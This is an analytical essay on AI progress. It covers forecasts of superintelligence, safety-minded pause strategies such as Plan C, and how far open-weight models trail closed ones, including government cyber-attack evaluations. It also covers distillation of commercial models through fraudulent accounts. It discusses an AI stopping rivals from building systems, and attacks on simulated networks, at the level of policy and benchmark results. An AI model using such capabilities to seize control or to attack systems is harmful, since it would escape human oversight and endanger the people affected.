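OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also describes uneven results. Udinmwen reports its finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. If people have to do the parts that AI can't, those parts limit how fast the whole project can go. Thomas Kwa analyses this limit for the surge in code at Anthropic. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half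 deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If coding became instant but the other half took as long as before, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, however much code the AI produced.

AI has probably begun to speed up research in at least one leading company. There is much less evidence that this company is pulling ahead of the other leaders. So for now, a few developers seem more likely to pull away from the rest than one developer is to pull away from all the others.

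### How soon

Forecasts differ by several years. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trends in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Segal says superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably as developers add data and compute, as many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal warns that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress.

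The early dates depend heavily on recent trends continuing, and METR's data on the acceleration cover only about a year. But people who expected little acceleration have just been wrong, so the later dates are uncertain too. If Todd's extrapolation is right, the world of many holders could start to break down in 2027. If superintelligence takes another five years or more, governments and companies will have much more time to adapt.

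### Plan C and the use of a lead

Some people who worry about AI safety want a few companies to get ahead. Scott Alexander's Plan C is the best-known version. Buterin, who opposes it because it fails his test of whether everyone could follow it, summarises the steps:

1. Companies that take safety seriously race to extend their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves. There may be only one such company by then.
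3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander's first choice is still Plan A, the global pause. The second choice, given in a reply to Buterin quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the safety-minded companies. As Mowshowitz summarises the reasoning, the global pause probably won't happen, so Plan C works in a large share of the futures that go well.

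Plan C gives the companies at most as much time for safety work as they have lead. If their nearest careless competitor is a month behind, they get a month at most, however far behind the open models are. Once the leaders stop, the others can use better AI tools to catch up, and if they progress twice as fast as the leaders did, a four-month lead lasts two months. The leaders would also have to keep their best models private, since selling access would let others learn from the outputs.

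What happens after the release is unclear. The careless companies would reach the same level soon afterwards, so the safe AI would have to protect everyone from their systems or stop them from building any. If it could reliably stop them, the result would be close to Bostrom's singleton. Plan C therefore needs a lead that followers cannot close in time, and if it works, there may no longer be many holders of advanced AI.

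In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a different use for a lead. One company would stop research on making its models more capable, announce that it had done so, and move its staff to safety work and products. It would define the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If the others didn't follow, it would start training again. A company with a lead of several months would have time to try this for a few weeks.

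Irving argues that conditional agreements between companies are no easier, because the companies would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about one another. But Irving's own plan has some of the same difficulty, because a company would have to judge whether its rivals had stopped, and it couldn't easily detect a secret training run.

Alexander's critics also question whether a safety-minded company in a race is defending anyone. Alexander compares such a company to Ukraine, which nobody should ask to surrender just because war is evil. Pace compares it to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels do, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace's comparison is closer in one respect, because Ukraine didn't create the danger it faces, whereas a company that builds superintelligence first adds to the danger. But Alexander's is stronger if the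 other companies would build it anyway and much less carefully.

### Whether open models are the urgent problem

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves such models, argues that restricting them does little about the danger of AI improving itself at the frontier. Current open models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work for long enough to improve themselves, danielms says, and smaller laboratories lack the compute to use them for this. The leading laboratories' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. danielms therefore sees stopping frontier development as the urgent step, perhaps through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act now before Congress, and this would not require a ban on open weights.

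This is a good answer to people who see open weights as the main cause of a runaway AI, but it doesn't address the fear that a few users will build a biological weapon, since those users would need far less compute than a laboratory trying to automate its research. The argument also applies only to current models. If the leading closed developers stopped and Moonshot caught up, a law against frontier development would have to cover Moonshot too, and Congress has no direct authority over a company in Beijing.

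## How far open models trail, and whether the gap holds

Published estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about six weeks to ten months. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating how long defenders have to prepare, or how long a leading laboratory could pause before open models caught up. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measure and which start and end dates they use, so some of it can be resolved.

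### From scores to months

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test and an open model first reaching the same score. OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, which reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025. The lag on those scores was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

One pair of models is weak evidence, so the analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier repeats the subtraction at steps of about five percentage points on each test. This gives about 110 usable results. The lag comes out wrong if nobody ran an important model on a benchmark, because a later model then gets credit for reaching the score first. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which results had this problem, then reviewed its decisions and restored some results it had thrown out.

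Subtracting dates gives the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will need to reach the level of today's best closed model. Nobody can measure it yet, because it depends on future models. The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace. If closed models improve faster, the forward-looking gap is longer.

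When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it trailed the US frontier by 4.4 to 5.3 months, looking backward. scaling01 also forecast that Chinese developers would need roughly 9 to 11 months from April to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with Moonshot getting there around 23 December. That forecast was probably a little pessimistic, because by early November Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, which is almost level with Mythos Preview, on the index that Raschka uses. But the forecast used a different index, so this isn't a clean test.

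The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. If a new open model arrived every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days between releases and average 109 days, or 3.6 months. So Raschka's two months at release and Epoch AI's average of four months are closer than they look.

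### One model, several answers

Epoch AI's index puts models and tests on a single scale. Each model has a capability *C*. Each test has a difficulty *D*, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

Epoch fits all these values together to predict the known scores as closely as possible. Models don't all have to be run on every test, and a hard test can separate two models that both do well on an easy one. With a slope of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty would score 50%, and a model 8 points higher would score 69%.

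In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, or four months, up from 7 points and three months in October 2025. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 7 points apart in the 2025 study but are less than 3 points apart in the 2026 data, so the scale has changed and the two point gaps are not comparable. The months are safer to compare, and an increase from three to four is small for rounded averages.

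Any single model's place on the index is uncertain, too. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, with a range from 148 to 159. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, released the previous August, and the high end is about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi. Some of this uncertainty affects every model at once and cancels out in a comparison, but it would be unwise to read much into a gap of a few weeks.

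The choice of index matters more. Kimi K3 had all of these lags in the same month:

| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | about 1.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from the day the weights came out (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| Epoch's index, preliminary score (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems (scaling01) | more than 7 months |

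The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short programming tasks, which Moonshot's models are good at. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for general ability, which seems right. A company looking for a cheap coding agent should care most about the first row, while someone worried about what open models will let people discover should look at the last two.

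Even in the o1-preview example, the measured lag depends on which tests are used. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on SemiAnalysis's composite of reasoning tests, and SemiAnalysis did not count the gap as closed until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. By that standard, open models took 8.5 months to catch up, about twice the 4.3 months calculated above.

### Public tests, private tests and weak hosting

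The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. The difference suggests that open developers train on public questions, or similar ones, more than closed developers do. If so, the private-test figure is closer to the true lag, and the lag in ordinary work may be even longer.

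A more innocent explanation is that testers run the open models badly. People with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and run the model on another host, which may have bugs that slightly lower its scores. Two of the private tests may also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have had to send their supposedly private questions through closed developers' services.

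The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. It first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores, then found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

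| Software test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 6 points on the public test to 36 on the unpublished one, as one would expect if GLM-5.2's developers had trained it for the public test. Opus 4.8's lead also grows in points, but this is weaker evidence because scores near 100% have less room to differ. Its odds of success (successes divided by failures) are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. These results therefore only moderately support the suspicion that public tests overstate how well open models perform.

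Test settings can also affect the measured lag. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics when CAISI did not use a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have found a longer lag.

Other evidence supports the longer estimates. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for, and found open models about seven months behind. SemiAnalysis gave Kimi K3 a higher composite score than Claude Fable 5 but still prefers Fable for its daily work, partly because Anthropic's tools are better and partly because benchmarks are a poor substitute for real tasks.

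### Hacking

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test.

One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A technically minded beginner could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 were for people with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

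The other kind of test was a complete attack on a simulated network. In "The Last Ones", a model starts inside a company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for hacking even at release.

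AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model might also stall because it can't follow a long plan, even if it knows how to perform the next step. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

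The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' list prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. Even so, an attacker who can afford dozens of attempts with a weaker model may do better than one who can afford a single attempt with a stronger one.

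AISI warned that open models had caught up with the closed models of February, but might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 hadn't repeated it by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether each model could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, "arbitrary code execution", for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. This outcome lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. In the multi-step attack "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

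That pattern fits *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, in which the security company Irregular says it thinks the remaining difference has less to do with knowledge of hacking than with staying organised and recovering from setbacks during a long operation. Lag estimates based on short tasks may therefore understate how far open models trail in real attacks.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI assessed it in September and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They also say that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, like Mythos Preview, which was then less than six months old. But two models that can both do this can still differ a lot in how often they succeed. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,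 Barry scored GLM-5.3 on a version of Epoch's index made only from hacking tests. By that measure, the lag in October was at the top of AISI's July range. The narrowing that AISI found may have stopped, or the two groups' tests may differ. Nobody has yet run all the same models on both.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Public releases are a poor guide to what closed laboratories have. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected defenders. Fable 5, which has nearly the same score on Epoch's index, went on general sale on 9 June.

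If an open model had matched both Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on 4 November, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag would have been 4.9 months counted from Fable 5's release, 6.9 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and 8.3 months from the day Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. The shortest figure is the right one for a customer choosing between products, but the longest is better for judging whether one company is getting too powerful.

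The longest figure still slightly overstates the gap between the laboratories, since Moonshot's staff also had their model before the public did. Closed developers probably hold their models back for longer. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. It puts the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 at about 114 days, so long delays aren't new and haven't obviously been growing. scaling01 suspects that more thorough safety testing at American laboratories adds about a month to the real lag.

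### Whether the gap is closing

On several trend lines, open models catch up soon. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* is the boldest projection, using the trend in one popular index to predict that open models would draw level on that date. By coincidence, Raschka also used 3 December when calculating, from a sister index by the same publisher, that the best open model was 93 days behind.

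SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open developers take to match the first important closed model of an era has roughly halved from each era to the next. They needed about 17 months in the first era, 8.5 months in the second and 4.8 months in the third, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. Measured in releases, however, the gap has not narrowed overall, because the leading closed developers have also sped up. By SemiAnalysis' count, the average interval between their releases fell from 213 days to 120 and then to 51. Dividing the catch-up times by those intervals puts open models 2.4 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third.

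Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued from September 2026, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, a follower that can learn from the leader's products can easily improve faster than the leader for a while, and its progress would probably slow as it got close.

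Epoch's index shows no sign of convergence between the best American and Chinese models, and scaling01's trend lines for the two never cross. Anthropic gained 25 points a year, or 18 excluding Mythos Preview, while Z.ai gained 16 and Moonshot and OpenAI about 14 each. The analysis of 17 benchmarks, which runs to roughly spring 2026, finds that the lag has grown since DeepSeek R1.

Open models have probably trailed closed ones by around three to five months on broad public measures since late 2024, apart from short swings after big releases. The lag is more like six to ten months on private tests and long tasks. There is little evidence that open models have caught up or that they are falling far behind.

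### America and China

Nearly all of these figures also measure the gap between the United States and China, because the best open models are Chinese. Counting only Chinese open models in the 17-benchmark analysis hardly changed the results from July 2024 onwards. Before then, open models as a whole trailed by less than Chinese ones did, because of Meta's Llama.

CAISI tends to find a larger gap between US and Chinese models than others do. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Two months later it put GLM-5.2 six months behind. scaling01's fitted trend for Chinese models also showed a lag of about six months in July. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the contest, but its use of unpublished tests probably better explains the longer lags. The analysis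 of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern with no government involved.

The gap between open and closed models could stop matching the gap between Chinese and American ones. Alibaba already keeps some of its largest models closed, so China's best model may one day be closed too. And an American company could release the best open model, although Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was about six months behind Claude when it came out in December.

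### Ten times less compute

The short lag is a little surprising, because in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho argues that a way of using compute more efficiently helps a poorer company catch up only if it helps that company more than its richer competitors. For example, a new method that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

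Ho first considers whether the poorer companies could make up for having less compute by inventing better methods. Scarcity pushes them to take risks on methods that save compute, and DeepSeek has invented some good ones. But finding new methods also takes compute, since researchers have to test ideas at a large scale, and most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments. Some inventions, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. The rich companies can also hire better researchers because they pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living.

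Copying is more promising, because researchers change jobs and gossip, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of o1. Ho gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. Second, MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything. Third, the rich companies can copy too, especially from open models.

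Ho thinks distillation could cut the compute a poorer company needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Overall, he concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the very front.

The measured lag provides a rough check on this. If effective compute doubles every six months, a company with a tenth as much should be about 20 months behind, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. If it doubles every three months, the company should be ten months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to a shortfall of only 1.6 times with six-month doubling and 2.5 times with three-month doubling. So the followers seem to have made up most of the tenfold difference, roughly as Ho's guess about distillation would suggest. With a nine-month lag, as on private tests, the shortfall would be 2.8 or 8 times, and at 8 times they would have made up hardly any of the difference.

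This calculation is crude because the tenfold figure is for whole budgets, including the cost of serving customers, and a company with few customers can put a larger share into training. But Epoch AI's estimates for individual models look similar, though those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of it on Epoch's index less than six months later. xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much as K2.5 and scored slightly lower, which shows that a company can waste a large advantage in compute.

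Ho wrote in April, before Kimi K3. The strong Chinese releases since then are consistent with his argument that such companies would struggle to reach the frontier, since they are still some months behind it. But the releases make it harder to believe that a shortage of compute will soon make open models uncompetitive.

### What would move the gap

The most obvious way the lag could grow is through a wider gap in compute. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips. American export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, and China's own chipmakers are behind. Ho thought the compute gap had not changed much by April 2026 but expected it to widen in the near term. He thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to shrink much in the next two to three years. Tang Jie, then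 Zhipu's chief executive, had said the gap might be widening.

Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run. scaling01 points out that in an open conflict, it would matter a great deal whether a country had a million of Nvidia's latest chips or only older, slower ones. China could be four months behind in the quality of its best model but much further behind in how much work its models can do.

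Closed developers could also pull ahead by learning from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes training in which a model keeps improving by trial and error, using feedback from its users, and calls this the first clear technical area that closed laboratories could dominate. Developers of open models see little of this feedback because other companies run their models. Using AI to speed up AI research would also favor closed developers.

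Several things could shrink the lag instead. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad through cloud services, and some obtain smuggled ones. Chinese chips are improving, and Zhipu has already trained one flagship model entirely on Huawei's. Ho sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government wants to push harder for advanced AI. Over a longer period, China is more likely to be able to make enough good chips of its own.

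Export controls might also affect open models in general less than their supporters expect, because not every open developer is short of compute. If OpenAI or Google published the weights of its best model, the lag would immediately fall to zero. But owning a lot of chips doesn't guarantee a better model. Amazon has some of the world's largest data centres, and its Ergo still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

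## What distillation transfers, and whether it can be stopped

If Ho is right that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, that explains much of how companies with a tenth of the compute stay only a few months behind. It would also give closed developers some control over the lag, because followers train their models on answers that the closed developers sell. The degree of control depends on what those models can learn from answers alone, and on whether anyone can keep followers from getting the answers.

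### The original method

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which named the method, presented it as a way for developers to shrink their own models, not copy a competitor's. It describes training small models to imitate accurate ones that are too expensive to run for large numbers of users. The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain a lot of what it has learned. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a much larger one than it gives "carrot", and the label "BMW" alone leaves out this difference.

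A classifier computes a score *zᵢ*, called a logit, for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

*qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)*

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose the logits for the three answers are 10, 4 and 0.

| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
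| 5 | 70% | 21% | 9% |

At temperature 1, both wrong answers are so close to zero that the difference between them hardly affects the student's training. At temperature 5 it matters a great deal. The student therefore trains at a raised temperature, and minimises a loss with two parts:

*L = −w T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − w) log q′*

Here *pᵢ* are the teacher's softened probabilities, *qᵢ* are the student's at the same temperature, and *q′* is the probability that the student gives the correct answer at temperature 1. The first part rewards the student for matching the teacher, and the second for being right. Raising the temperature shrinks the first part's influence on training by a factor of *T*², so the formula multiplies that part by *T*² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when the second part had a much smaller weight than the first.

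On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the large network gave to other digits being 3s. The result is still striking, though somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the correction using the test images.

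### What a paid account allows

A language model produces probabilities in the same way, for every token it might write next. But Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original method doesn't work through a paid service, because the service doesn't reveal the information it needs. The customer gets text, and can only train the student to make that text more likely:

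*L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

In this formula, *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer. The distiller needs a good set of prompts, the teacher's answers to them, and a reasonably capable model to train.

Text gives the student the same information as the probabilities, but much more slowly. A distiller could estimate the teacher's probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer came up. But it would pay for every answer, and in the example above, "garbage truck" would come up about once in 400 answers and "carrot" about once in 22,000. The distiller does better to ask many different questions and collect the working as well as the result. A 2,000-token solution gives the student 2,000 predictions to learn from, compared with perhaps three or four from a final answer alone.

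The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and training pushes the student towards the answers that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way. To train on the scores, the distiller needs its own system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

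Other uses are further from copying. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solve them, and score training data, and Alibaba had it help build the simulated environments where agents practise. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly benign work, in which a developer uses a lot of tokens to turn existing data into a small amount of very good data. Such work makes a rule against distillation hard to write, because an ordinary software company might also use Claude to clean up its data.

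### Why the student still has to practise

Worked solutions show a student model how to complete a task, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the student has a 1% chance at each step of doing something its teacher would not have done. It would get through a 10-step task without deviating about 90% of the time, but a 200-step task only about 13% of the time. Once it deviates, it may be in a situation that none of its examples covered.

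Reinforcement learning deals with this problem directly. The model tries the task itself, a program or a grader checks the result, and training strengthens whatever worked. Lambert says generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reaches the same conclusion. Distillation helps with reasoning, but a company that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still has to build practice environments and do the training itself.

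This limits how much a follower can save. The limit is tighter for agents that work for hours than for models that answer exam questions, which may be one reason open models trail further on long tasks. But followers can still compete. Lambert says the Chinese laboratories' published research clearly shows that they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, despite their shortage of chips.

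### How much it yields

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI lists the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
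| Student, Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A small student keeps more of its teacher's score on easier tests. The 7B model keeps 95% on MATH but only 70% on AIME. The smallest model scores just 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The 32B student needs much less memory than R1 but only slightly less computation, because R1 is a mixture of experts and uses a fraction of its parameters for each token.

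Ho estimates that distillation let these students match other models' GPQA scores with several times less compute for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. He finds so large a difference between two tests suspicious and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of how it was trained, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, "mini" models are often worse at recalling many facts.

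From this, Ho tentatively concludes that a severalfold saving is possible across a wide range of abilities. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it in every area. In all of these cases, though, the distiller owned the teacher or could use openly published ones. A company that buys text from a competitor trying to prevent distillation will probably save less.

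Lambert is more sceptical and expects the benefits to be very uneven. A laboratory with no training set-up for an ability can improve enormously by copying the leader in it, but researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and finding out which outputs help is itself a research problem. He does not think distillation is crucial to Chinese laboratories' post-training results, and doubts that anyone could easily measure how many months it takes off their lag. He describes it as a way to buy compute, since getting a forbidden account is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives distillation more weight, saying it helps China's developers follow even faster.

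This disagreement is large compared with open models' lag of about four months. Suppose distillation makes a follower's compute worth three times as much. That advantage equals about nine and a half months of progress if effective compute doubles every six months, and nearly five if it doubles every three. On Ho's estimate, then, open models would be roughly five to ten months further behind without distillation. If Lambert is right, the difference would be hard to detect.

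### What the accusers have counted

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation. In February 2026 it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and in September it named seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
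| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

Lambert guesses that each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax at between 150 and 400 billion tokens. He and his colleagues used 20 billion tokens of examples at a similar stage of training Olmo 3, and he says the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model.

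Interconnects calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. By the same method, they come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Both can be right, because a small amount of text can teach a model to reason but add little to one that already reasons well. DeepSeek also used some of the exchanges for grading, which yields very little text to train on.

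The September totals overstate how much training data the companies collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's, saving at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude for some of its ordinary engineering. But the totals leave out some data too, because SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and nobody has counted those.

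*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the American think tank SCSP, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. These numbers come from Anthropic's own disclosures in February and June, so the paper does not independently confirm them. Its figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the 151 million in the table.

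Other American organisations have made similar accusations. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that Google found commercially motivated groups prompting Gemini thousands of times to learn how it works. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core" of their strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of that month.

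The best evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Distillation is clearly routine in China, and developers have often been open about it. But these projects were small, and they don't show how much of Kimi K3 came from Claude.

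An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The timing only partly supports this. On Epoch's index, as read off a chart by SCSP, the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns Anthropic has counted, and the three agencies date the extraction only from "at least late 2024". Chinese developers may have learned a lot from GPT-4 before anybody was counting, but they were also improving their engineering. SCSP warns that the scores alone don't show why the gap narrowed.

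### The companies' answers

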